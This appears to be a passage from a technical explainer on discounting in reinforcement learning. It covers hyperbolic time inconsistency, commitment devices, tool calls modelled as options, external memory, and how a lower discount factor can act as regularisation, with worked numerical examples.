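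In discrete time, let d(t) be the weight at delay t. The agent prefers a reward a at delay t to a larger reward b one step later if a/b is greater than d(t + 1)/d(t). If this ratio of weights differs between two delays, we can choose a and b so that a/b lies between the two ratios, and the agent's preference will reverse as the rewards approach. In the example above, the ratio is 11/12 at a delay of ten days and 1/2 at a delay of zero, and 10/15 lies between them. To rule out every reversal, the ratio must be the same at all delays. If we call it γ, then d(t) = γᵗ. Conversely, when an exponential discounter moves n steps forward in time, all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, 1/γⁿ, so its preferences can't reverse.

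The theorem doesn't cover weights that depend on the calendar date. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday, September 26. Any extra weight he gives it because it is his birthday stays the same as the date approaches, while weight based on how near the date is changes every day.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to agents whose discounting changes with age, so that they may use a different list of weights at each step. They prove that such an agent's plans are consistent exactly when the weights it uses at any later age are a constant multiple of the weights it originally gave to the same dates. An agent that counts all rewards before step 1,000 equally and ignores everything afterwards meets this condition. So does an agent that uses the weight 1/(1 + kt) but always measures t from the day it started. In the example with 10 and 15, this second agent still compares 10/11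 with 15/12 on day ten, and it waits.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't meet the condition, because its horizon moves forward with every step. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, or continue and get nothing for that step. The reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent always sees a better reward one step ahead, so it continues forever and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 passes up the 1/2 and the 2/3 but takes the 3/4.

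Chess programs that search to a fixed depth have this kind of moving window. Lattimore and Hutter note that it rarely seems to cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also show that the loss from inconsistency, measured by the agent's original weights, can't be much larger than the total change in its weights over time. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off an exponential discount far enough ahead.

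### Why the one-step Bellman recursion fails

The Bellman equation lets an agent calculate the value of the next state as if it were already there, then multiply that value by γ. This works because every later reward has γ times the weight today that it will have tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting has no such common factor. With k = 1, the rewards on the next three days have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 today and will have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 tomorrow, so today's weights are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of tomorrow's.

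*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. An agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise on the next step for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 one step later. At either of the first two steps, it can instead go home for a reward of 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home.

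The value of being at the gym, calculated there, is therefore 0. But the exercise and its benefit contribute −8 + 10 = 2 to the original plan, and multiplying 0 by a discount factor cannot give 2.

We can repair the recursion by keeping track of how long ago the agent made its plan. If Vₙ(s) is the best value available from state s when discounting starts at delay n, then

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ d(n) · r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₊₁(s′) ].

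In the example, V₁ at the gym is 2, and V₀ at the start is −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct. But each state now needs a separate value for every delay, up to a thousand values in a task of 1,000 steps. The resulting plan is also best only from the starting point, so an agent that resets n to 0 at the gym will still go home.

When the policy is fixed, the average of exponentials avoids the extra values because each exponential value has its own ordinary Bellman equation. Averaging the best value for each γ doesn't work. At the gym, the best action is to go home for γ = 0.5 and to exercise for γ = 0.9, so averaging the two best values would assume that the agent can do both.

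### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

When preferences change over time, "the optimal policy" has no single meaning. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) trace three types of agent back to Strotz in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*.

A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment and assumes it will follow that plan. At the gym, it buys the membership and then goes home, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had never joined. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker who discounts hyperbolically and finds quitting harder the longer he delays. The difficulty grows as e^(t/2) with a delay of t and is weighted by 1/(1 + t), so the discounted difficulty is lowest at t = 1. At every moment until shortly before the end of his life, his best plan is to quit one unit of time later, so he never quits.

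A sophisticated agent predicts that its preferences will change. It treats its later decisions as the moves of other players, usually called its later selves, and works backwards from what they will do. It foresees that it would go home from the gym, so it doesn't buy the membership. The solution to this game is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that the agent has no reason to depart from at any single step if it expects to follow it at every other step.

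Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists in their setting, where policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, but there can be more than one. In the stopping example, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two equilibria. It can be ready to stop at every odd step or at every even step, and it collects 1/2 in one case and 2/3 in the other. If the policy may depend only on the current state, the agent may need to choose at random. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, study a procedure that searches for an equilibrium by repeatedly improving a randomised policy. It converges when discounting is strong enough, but with weak discounting it can alternate between two policies forever, even in a problem with two states and only one equilibrium.

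Sophistication doesn't help in the example with 10 and 15. On day 0 the agent may know that it will take the 10, but it has no earlier choice that would prevent this. It needs a commitment device, which removes the option of taking the 10 or attaches a penalty to it. An account that stays locked until day 11 would secure the 15, which is worth 1.25 on day 0, compared with 0.91 for the 10. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.34 on day 0 for the lock. A fine for taking the 10 also works if it is more than 2.5, because on day 10 the agent prefers the 10 by that amount. The agent has to arrange either device before day 9, because after that it prefers the 10.

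Strotz's examples of such devices were Christmas savings clubs, which people joined despite low returns, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine. He thought uncertainty about the future kept commitment from being more common, since people also pay to keep their options open. In the example, a lock is worth buying for 0.1 on day 0 if the agent is sure about its needs, but not if it may urgently need the 10 on day ten.

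Whether a learning agent values commitment depends on how it calculates values. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) explain commitment using a learner that combines several exponential discount rates. This learner can discount the reward on the locked path by its full delay from the present, as the agent in the example does on day 0. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that a rival model, which adjusts a single value estimate to make it hyperbolic, could also learn to commit if the model were slightly modified. The ability to commit therefore doesn't show which method an agent uses.

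### Is hyperbolic discounting an error?

Hyperbolic discounting is arguably an error because a naive hyperbolic discounter can end up with an outcome that it considers worse at every moment. In the example with 10 and 15, a bank could charge the agent 0.3 on day 0 to lock the money away and 2 on day 10 to release it. The agent would agree both times and end up with the 10 it would have received anyway, minus 2.3 in fees. An exponential discounter with the same rewards would never buy both services.

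Sozou's derivation supports hyperbolic discounting. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and the agent has an exponential prior over it, 1/(1 + kt) is the correct probability that a reward at delay t will still be available. An agent that used any single exponential would misjudge this probability at some delays. If the hazard is known, the matching exponential is best. Fedus and colleagues add that the choice of curve matters only when the agent must choose between a smaller early reward and a larger late one.

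But the derivation justifies the hyperbola only for valuations made at the start. In the example, an agent that reaches day ten with both rewards still available has evidence that the hazard is low. Its average estimate of the hazard has fallen from 1 per day to 1/11 per day, and the chance that the 15 survives until tomorrow is 11/12. Waiting is therefore worth 13.75, more than the 10 available now, so the agent keeps to its plan. It reverses its choice only if it discards this evidence and applies the original curve again. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also implies that the agent keeps to its plan, because the updated weights are a constant multiple of the original ones.

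Dasgupta and Maskin make a similar criticism of Sozou's model as an explanation of reversals. They separate two easily confused meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". The first concerns different choices considered at the same time. An agent that has just arrived may rightly choose 10 now over 15 tomorrow, and also 15 in eleven days over 10 in ten. The second concerns the same choice considered at different times, and here Sozou's model predicts no reversal. Dasgupta and Maskin say that it predicts the opposite, a growing resolve to wait, because the estimated hazard falls as the agent survives. In this example, however, the resolve stays the same. The 15 is worth 1.375 times as much as the 10 on both day 0 and day 10, because the original plan already allowed for what the agent would learn by surviving.

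Discounting is also exponential if each day's hazard is a new, independent draw from the same prior. The chance of surviving any one day is then 1/(1 + k), so the chance of surviving t days is 1/(1 + k)^t.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that a reversal can also be right when the timing of a reward is uncertain. Their blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush whose fruit is worth more but probably ripens later. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should be ripe by day ten, the blackberries are worth 12 and should be ripe by day fifteen, the crows come at a rate of 0.1 per day, and each bush has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. On day 0, the raspberries are worth 5.0 and the blackberries 5.3. If neither has ripened by day nine, the raspberries are worth 9.1 and the blackberries 7.9, so the bird should switch, even though it discounts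 exponentially throughout. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and most of that chance has gone by day nine.

On this view, an animal with instincts suited to such situations makes a mistake only outside them, for example in a laboratory where the delays are fixed. The same behaviour can therefore have several explanations. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that people who doubt a promise of payment can have an effective discount rate that declines with delay, even if their underlying time preference is exponential. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account leaves out simple dislike of waiting. If that dislike causes the curve, uncertainty about the hazard doesn't justify it.

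Hyperbolic discounting is exactly right for a designed agent if each episode has its own constant hazard, the agent's prior over that hazard is exponential, and the agent makes one choice at the start that it can't revise. If it can choose again later, it should either keep measuring delay from the start of the episode or update its estimate of the hazard. The two methods lead to the same decisions.

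## What tools and memory change in the calculation, and what they do not

An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 300 steps away 5% of its full weight, whether or not the agent has a search engine or a notebook. In the Bellman equation, a tool adds actions to the set being maximised over or changes where actions lead. Memory lets the agent tell apart situations that look the same. Neither changes the γ that multiplies the value of the next state. Both can still change behaviour a great deal, because the effect of a distant reward also depends on how soon the agent can reach it and whether the agent knows it exists.

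This holds for an explicit maximiser, but a reward-trained network need not contain a discount factor. A note telling a language model to think about next year could make it act more patiently, though that would be a change in behaviour caused by the text.

### Tools that shorten the delay

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or check 300 records, one per step, and receive 10 at the end. With γ = 0.99, the 10 is worth 0.49 now, so the agent takes the 1. If a script can check ten records per step, the job takes 30 steps and the 10 is worth 7.4, so the agent does the job. It would give up as much as 6.4 in immediate reward to get the script, or write the script itself if that took fewer than 200 steps.

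The discount horizon is still 100 steps, but 100 steps now cover 1,000 records instead of 100. If the customer pays on step 300 however early the agent finishes, the payment is still worth 0.49 with the script.

A faster tool can also turn an agent away from a distant goal. An agent choosing between a reward of 2 after 100 steps, worth 0.73 after discounting, and a reward of 10 after 250 steps, worth 0.81, will choose the larger reward. If a tool halves the delay of the smaller reward, its value rises to 1.21, and the agent chooses the smaller reward instead.

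### Tool calls as options

Many tool calls take longer than one basic step. A standard way to model them is as options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by the states in which the agent may start it, the policy it follows while the option runs, and the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) models tool use by vision-language models similarly. A call opens a sub-episode, the tool runs, and the model continues writing when it has the result.

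If the agent chooses among options and lets each one run to its end, the Bellman equation becomes

V\*(s) = max over o of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV\*(s′) ].

Here o is an option, k is the number of basic steps it takes, and s′ is the state in which it stops. Both k and s′ can be random. This is called the semi-Markov Bellman equation because the time between decisions varies. When k = 1, it reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

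A call that lasts k basic steps is discounted by γᵏ, so the total discount depends only on the number of basic steps. If a reward lies 1,000 steps away and the agent reaches it with twenty calls of 50 steps, each call multiplies the reward's value by γ⁵⁰, or 0.605. Together they multiply it by γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves about 0.004% of the value. A single call of 1,000 steps or 1,000 separate actions would give the same result.

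When a call's duration is random, its average length can be a poor guide to the discount. Suppose one tool always takes 300 steps, while another takes 10 steps half the time and 590 the other half, so both average 300. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of the first keeps 5% of its weight, while a reward at the end of the second keeps 45% on average, nearly all of it from the fast runs. Sutton and colleagues store the average of γᵏ, where k is the duration, for each state in which the option can stop, so the planner never has to treat the duration separately.

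An option that only combines actions the agent already had can't raise the highest achievable value because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the agent could do just as well by choosing those actions one at a time. The script in the earlier example is different, because no sequence of the old actions would have checked 300 records in 30 steps.

### What options save

Even an option that adds no new ability can save a lot of computation. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with the goal in one of the hallways and γ = 0.9. They computed values by applying the Bellman equation in rounds. With single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round. With options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its exits, two rounds were enough to find an optimal policy for the whole grid.

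If the goal is in the middle of a room, however, the agent can't reach it with the hallway options alone and needs the single moves too. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998) note in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* that adding options can slow the calculation down. If the initial estimates are all too high, each round has to bring them down. With extra options, each round takes the maximum over more overestimates, so the estimates can't fall faster than before and may fall more slowly.

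Learning can benefit in the same way as planning. In the version of Q-learning that Sutton and colleagues use, the agent updates the value of starting an option when the option ends. A reward 1,000 steps away can therefore affect the estimated value at the start after twenty updates instead of 1,000, but its discounted value there is still only 0.004% of the reward.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) argues that options are useful because agents have limited time to compute. In its model, the agent incurs a deliberation cost each time it chooses a new option, but not while an option runs. Suppose this cost is 1, γ is 0.99 and an option continues after each step with probability 0.98. The option's discounted duration is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34 steps, so the deliberation cost is about 0.03 per step, compared with 1 per step for an agent that deliberates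 at every step. The deliberation cost can also have its own discount factor, so an agent can give weight to distant rewards while considering only the computation it has to do soon.

Longer options make an agent slower to react. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors that fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues, 2021) studies the simplest case, in which the agent repeats one action for a fixed number of steps. It bounds the resulting loss with a task-dependent quantity called the price of inertia, and shows that the loss can be offset because learning is easier over a shorter sequence of decisions. Sutton and colleagues recover some of the loss by letting the agent interrupt an option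 when another has become better. For a hyperbolic discounter, though, a call it can't interrupt may be useful as a commitment device.

### Discounting per step or per decision

When an agent makes one call per round of a loop, the programmer may apply γ once per round without considering how long a call lasts. This is discounting per decision. The table compares it with discounting per basic step at γ = 0.99. In the last row, the agent adds up the rewards within a call without discounting them.

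| | Per basic step | Per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon with calls of 50 steps | 100 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Weight of a reward after 30 single steps | 74% | 74% |
| Weight of a reward after 20 calls of 50 steps | 0.004% | 82% |
| Value of 1 per basic step forever, in calls of 50 steps | 100 | 5,000 |

Discounting per decision changes the objective, because the value of a reward then depends on how the agent divides up its time, even if the reward arrives at the same moment. In the table, an agent that discounts this way prefers a reward after 1,000 basic steps, taken in twenty calls, to the same reward after 30 single steps. The semi-Markov equation does not change the objective.

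The new objective also encourages the agent to make its calls longer. *Towards Automatic Actor-Critic Solutions to Continuous Control* (2021) warns that an agent that doesn't discount within repeated actions will favour long repeats, because the reward within them counts at full weight. In the last row of the table, 500-step calls would be worth 50,000. The agent would choose them even if they earned half as much reward per step as 50-step calls.

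If every call has the same length, discounting per decision simply makes the agent more patient, which the designer could have done directly by raising the discount factor. For example, with calls of 50 basic steps, γ = 0.99 per decision is equivalent to about 0.9998 per basic step for rewards that arrive between calls. If lengths vary, no single discount factor per basic step is equivalent, but the agent's plans stay consistent because each further decision still multiplies all later weights by the same factor.

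Discounting per decision is sometimes right. If a run has a 1% chance of failing each time the agent makes a call, and no chance of failing while the call runs, then γ = 0.99 per call is the correct survival probability. But if the discount stands for interest on money, it has to depend on elapsed time. Training a language model with a discount per token or per turn raises the same question of whether to discount by step or by time.

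A horizon can also seem to shrink when the objective is unchanged. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that holding each action for k steps gives a decision problem with discount γᵏ and a horizon of 1/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the discount is 0.904 and the horizon is about 10.5 decisions, down from 100. Each decision now lasts ten steps, so the horizon covers about the same stretch of time as before.

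### Planners and simulators

A planner or simulator lets an agent predict the results of its actions further ahead, but it does not bring any reward closer. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can search ten steps ahead and has no value function to estimate rewards beyond that. It can take a reward of 1 now or follow a path that leads to a reward of 10 after 200 steps. The later reward has a discounted value of 1.34, so it is the better choice, but a ten-step search misses it. With a simulator that runs 200 steps ahead, the agent would find the later reward and choose it.

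If the reward of 10 is 300 steps away, the simulator will find it too, but the agent will still take the reward of 1, because discounting reduces the 10 to 0.49. Better foresight helps an agent whose planning is limited by computation, but not one that already knows about the distant reward and discounts it too heavily to act on it.

Simulation also takes time. If the agent has to wait n steps for the answer, the path to the reward of 10 is worth 1.34γⁿ when the agent starts waiting. This falls below 1 at n = 30, so a simulation that takes 30 steps or more isn't worth running, even if the agent is certain it will find the reward.

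An agent may also fail to use a simulator well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto marked cells. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, but its average over all the tasks rose by only one percentage point. Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator, including Llama-4-Maverick, which used it in nearly every case. Many of the failures came from models that kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress. Requiring every model to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task.

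Because the copy was exact, poor predictions can't explain the result. Qian and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble deciding when to simulate and what to do with the answer. The newest model they tested is more than a year old, so current models may do better. Simulation has helped in other set-ups. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a system called MCP-Cosmos, in which agents made more successful tool calls because they first refined their plans in a simulator.

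### Memory as part of the decision problem

So far the agent has known the state of the world. In a *partially observable* problem, it receives only an observation, which several states may share. A memoryless policy chooses actions using only the latest observation, so it has to treat these states alike.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling illustrate this in *Learning Policies with External Memory* using a cart that drives along a corridor to pick up a load and brings it back for a reward. In the middle of the corridor, the cart should go right if it is empty and left if it is full, but it can't see whether it is loaded, so its observation is the same in both cases. A memoryless policy that always makes the same move there can't complete the trip.

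One bit of external memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and to 0 at the loading point, and in between it goes right if the bit is 1 and left if it is 0. The policy is still memoryless in that it depends only on the current observation, but that observation now includes the bit.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, give a general definition. An external memory consists of

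- a set M of possible memory contents;
- a set W of writing actions;
- a rule Γ (unrelated to γ) that gives the probability of each new content after the agent writes and acts;
- a distribution η from which the initial content comes.

At each step the agent sees a pair (o, m), where o is its observation and m is the memory content, and chooses a pair (a, w), where a acts on the world and w acts on the memory. The world responds to a as it did before, and the rewards and their weights are unchanged.

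The best policy with memory is at least as good as the best memoryless policy without it, because the agent can ignore the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that if the memory can record everything about the past that matters for acting well, the best memoryless policy on the pair (o, m) is as good as the best policy that uses the full history. How much the memory must hold is separate from how long it must hold it. If the cart's corridor is 500 cells long, the cart must remember something from up to 500 steps ago, but one bit is still enough.

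The bit doesn't extend how far ahead the cart plans. The round trip in that corridor takes about 1,000 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the reward is discounted to about 0.004% of its full value when the cart sets off. The cart would stay where it is if that immediately earned it even a thousandth of the reward, although the bit would have guided it perfectly.

Learning to use a memory can also be hard even when a good policy exists. In a task by Toro Icarte and colleagues, every observation looks the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it performs actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory can store the last action. An agent that follows the correct policy learns that when the memory contains action 2, performing action 3 brings the reward. It may then skip action 1 and immediately perform and store action 2, because the memory then looks just as it does on the correct path, one step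 from the reward.

Q-learning estimates an action's value from the value of what follows. It gives this shortcut a value of γ and the correct first action, which is two steps from the reward, a value of γ². At γ = 0.9 these are 0.9 and 0.81, so the agent prefers the shortcut, even though its true value is zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that Q-learning kept switching between the correct policy and one that earned nothing. Adding up the actual rewards over many steps before updating reduces the problem, and so does a larger memory. The training method Temporal Value Transport uses memory differently. It credits a distant reward to the earlier step that the agent later recalls, which does change the return the agent learns from.

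### When writing a note pays

If writing a note costs c now and brings a gain of g after d steps, it is worth writing when

c < γᵈ · g.

If the agent will need the note only with probability q, the right-hand side becomes q · γᵈ · g. Any reward the agent loses by finding and reading the note later is subtracted from g.

Suppose a driver parks on level four at eight in the morning and returns at six in the evening. Writing down the level takes effort worth 0.1 and saves a search worth 20. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the ten-hour delay reduces the 20 to 0.048, so the note isn't worth writing. With γ = 0.999 per minute, the saving is worth 11, so it is. The discount factor determines whether the driver has a reason to use a notebook, even though the notebook would work equally well in both cases.

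The formula for how long a reward is worth waiting for also gives the longest useful delay between writing a note and using it. At γ = 0.99, a note that gains ten times the reward given up to write it is worth writing only if it is used within 229 steps. Even a note that saves 1 unit of reward every 100 steps, forever, is worth only 0.58 at the time of writing.

The main drawback of writing a note is often the time it takes. If this takes one step, everything else comes one step later, which reduces the value of carrying on from V to γV, a loss of (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.99 and V = 50, the loss is 0.5, so a note that adds 10 to the reward when it is used is worth writing if the agent will need it within 298 steps.

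Peshkin and colleagues point out that the designer can avoid this extra discounting by letting the agent write and act in the same step. But the agent then has to choose among all combinations of action and memory content, so ten bits of memory multiply the number of actions by 1,024. They also suggest giving writing its own step and leaving that step undiscounted. This restores the original objective if the extra step exists only because of how the program works. If writing really takes time, leaving it undiscounted changes the objective, as discounting per decision does.

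Some records require nothing extra from the agent because it makes them by acting. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) finds that an agent's environment can serve as external memory even when the agent doesn't deliberately write anything to it. In this case c = 0, so the condition holds at every delay, and even a very impatient agent can end up with a useful record of the distant past.

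### Memory that outlasts the episode

In the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, each episode starts with fresh memory contents drawn from η. Suppose instead that the notebook keeps its contents between episodes. The agent can then use information from earlier episodes, but its return still adds up the rewards of one episode only.

A note that helps only in a later episode then adds nothing to the current return, even with γ = 1, because the sum stops when the episode ends. The agent therefore has no reason to give up any reward to write it. It will still read and use whatever notes it finds, and it may leave useful ones behind if it wrote them for its own use earlier in the episode.

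Whether training favours such notes depends on how it assigns credit. Suppose that writing a note at the end of an episode reduces reward by 0.5, and finding one at the start of an episode adds 3. A policy that always writes notes earns 2.5 more per episode on average than one that never does, because each episode starts with the note from the one before. If a designer trains many agents, each with its own lasting notebook, and keeps those with the best average scores, this selection favours the agents that write notes. But if the training method judges each action only by the rewards in the rest of its own episode, it counts the loss of 0.5 but not the gain of 3, which comes in the next episode. The agent will then learn to stop writing notes, and every later episode will earn 2.5 less.

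To make an agent value the gain, the designer has to change the objective so that the return extends across the episode boundary. A lasting notebook doesn't make that change on its own. If the discount keeps running from one episode into the next, a note written 50 steps before the end of one episode and used 50 steps into the next has a delay of 100 steps, and its gain keeps 37% of its weight.

### Which limit each mechanism relieves

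The examples use γ = 0.99.

| Mechanism | Limit it relieves | Example of the effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tool | Delay | A reward arrives after 30 steps instead of 300, so its weight rises from 5% to 74% | The weight of a reward at any given delay |
| Discounting per decision | Unit of time | With calls of 50 steps, the discount horizon grows from 100 to 5,000 basic steps | The number γ, but not the objective |
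| Planner or simulator | Computation | The agent finds a reward of 10 at delay 200 and prefers it to 1 now | At delay 300, the agent still prefers the 1 |
| Options discounted per basic step | Computation, learning signal | Twenty decisions or updates span 1,000 steps | A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004% of its weight |
| External memory within an episode | Information | One bit tells the cart what happened 500 steps ago | The discount on whatever the agent gains from a note |
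| Memory kept between episodes | Information | The agent starts with notes from earlier episodes | Rewards in later episodes have zero weight |

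## Experiments that vary the discount in trained agents

An agent trained with a lower discount factor (γ) can learn a policy that earns more, even if its designer scores that policy with a higher γ or no discount. This can happen when the agent knows its environment only from a limited number of observations, as most trained agents do. An agent that knew its environment exactly and could compute the best policy for any γ would gain nothing by planning with a lower γ than the designer's.

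Suppose a factory can keep an old machine that earns 0.5 per step forever, or install a new one that earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step until it breaks down. The owner discounts at 0.99 per step. The new machine has a 5% chance of breaking down after each working step. But the agent has watched one for only twenty steps and seen no breakdown, which happens 36% of the time, so in its model the machine never breaks.

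| γ used for planning | Old machine | New machine, in the model | Choice | True value of the choice at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | Old | 50 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 90.4 | New | 15.2 |

The agent that plans with the owner's discount factor does worse because its model is wrong about the distant future, and a high γ gives that future more weight. If the new machine really never broke, planning with γ = 0.9 would cost the owner 40.4.

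### A bound with two terms

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. In their setup, the designer scores policies with an evaluation discount factor (γₑ here), while the agent plans with a guidance discount factor, γ. The agent observes n outcomes of every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. The planning loss is the largest gap in value, across all starting states, between this policy and the truly optimal one, with both scored in the real environment using γₑ.

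If the agent knows the rewards, and they lie between 0 and Rmax, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ Rmax · (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from ignoring late rewards. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two discount horizons, so for γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99 it is (100 − 10) · Rmax, or 90 · Rmax. It falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second term is the loss from the inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the discount horizon and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

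Take ten states, two actions, Rmax = 1 and δ = 5%, and let N be 1,024, the number of all possible policies.

| Samples per action in each state | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 + 5.2 = 95.2 | 0 + 522 = 522 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 + 0.5 = 90.5 | 0 + 52 = 52 |

The bound favours γ = 0.9 until there are about 330,000 samples for every action in every state. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, so a bound of 522 gives no information and one of 95 gives very little. The formula explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is far too loose for a designer to use in choosing γ.

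N also depends on γ, which gives another way to understand the result. With γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, unless there are ties. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of possible optima, and that for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. In the example, that is at least 256 of the 1,024. An agent with a high γ is choosing from a larger set, so with little data it is more likely to overfit, choosing a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the sample.

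To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, and fixed γₑ at 0.99. The agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions and planned with each of eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs its average stayed well below 0.99. Choosing γ by how well the resulting policy does on data held back from planning, a standard remedy, came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data.

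These problems favour a low γ. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so one choice has little effect on where the agent is several steps later. An agent with a short horizon would lose much more in a long corridor with a reward at the end.

The same trade-off applies to look-ahead depth. In RockSample, a rock-collecting task, Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search program the true rules but let it simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. They tried search depths of up to 20 steps, in episodes that last hundreds of steps. An intermediate depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. With few simulations, a deep search has few samples for each line of play, so its comparisons are mostly noise.

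### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is any method that deliberately restrains a learner so that it fits chance patterns less closely. One common kind adds a penalty on large numbers inside the model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering γ amounts to such a penalty in temporal-difference learning. This method moves the estimated value V(s) of a state towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Each update is proportional to the gap between the two, which we can rewrite as

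r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s) ].

The first three terms in the brackets make up an ordinary update with the higher discount factor γₑ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero. With γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the rewards are 10% larger and the pull is a tenth of the current estimate. The factor in front of the brackets only makes the steps about 9% smaller.

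The pull acts only on states in the data, and it is much weaker on a state the agent has seen once than on one it has seen a hundred times, although the rarely seen state has the less reliable estimate. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly, and confirmed this in a small grid world with γₑ = 0.99. They also found that a low γ helped more when the agent moved slowly between regions, so that a short run was a poor sample of the whole grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the value estimates, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well in these tests.

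They then trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using a neural-network method called TD3. They limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer, ran every setting with 20 random seeds, and scored the final policies by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 did best. With fewer steps, lower values were generally better, although the results differed a good deal between robots. The penalty and the low γ were no longer interchangeable, and each worked better in some tasks. So the benefit extends beyond small tables of states, but its size and the best γ have to be found by trial for each task.

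### When the agent cannot see the whole state

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) later studied whether a short horizon also helps when the agent's view of the world is incomplete. They split the planning loss differently, into a bias from planning with a lower γ in a perfect model and a variance from errors in the model. They measure the loss against the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer changes the optimal policy.

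Their bounds on both parts are small when the agent's actions have little effect on the next state. As an extreme case, a shop whose recommendation today doesn't affect what customers want tomorrow can use γ = 0 and lose nothing, because its choice affects only the immediate reward.

To study incomplete observation, Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and grouped the states into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and with a single observation, γ = 0 was enough.

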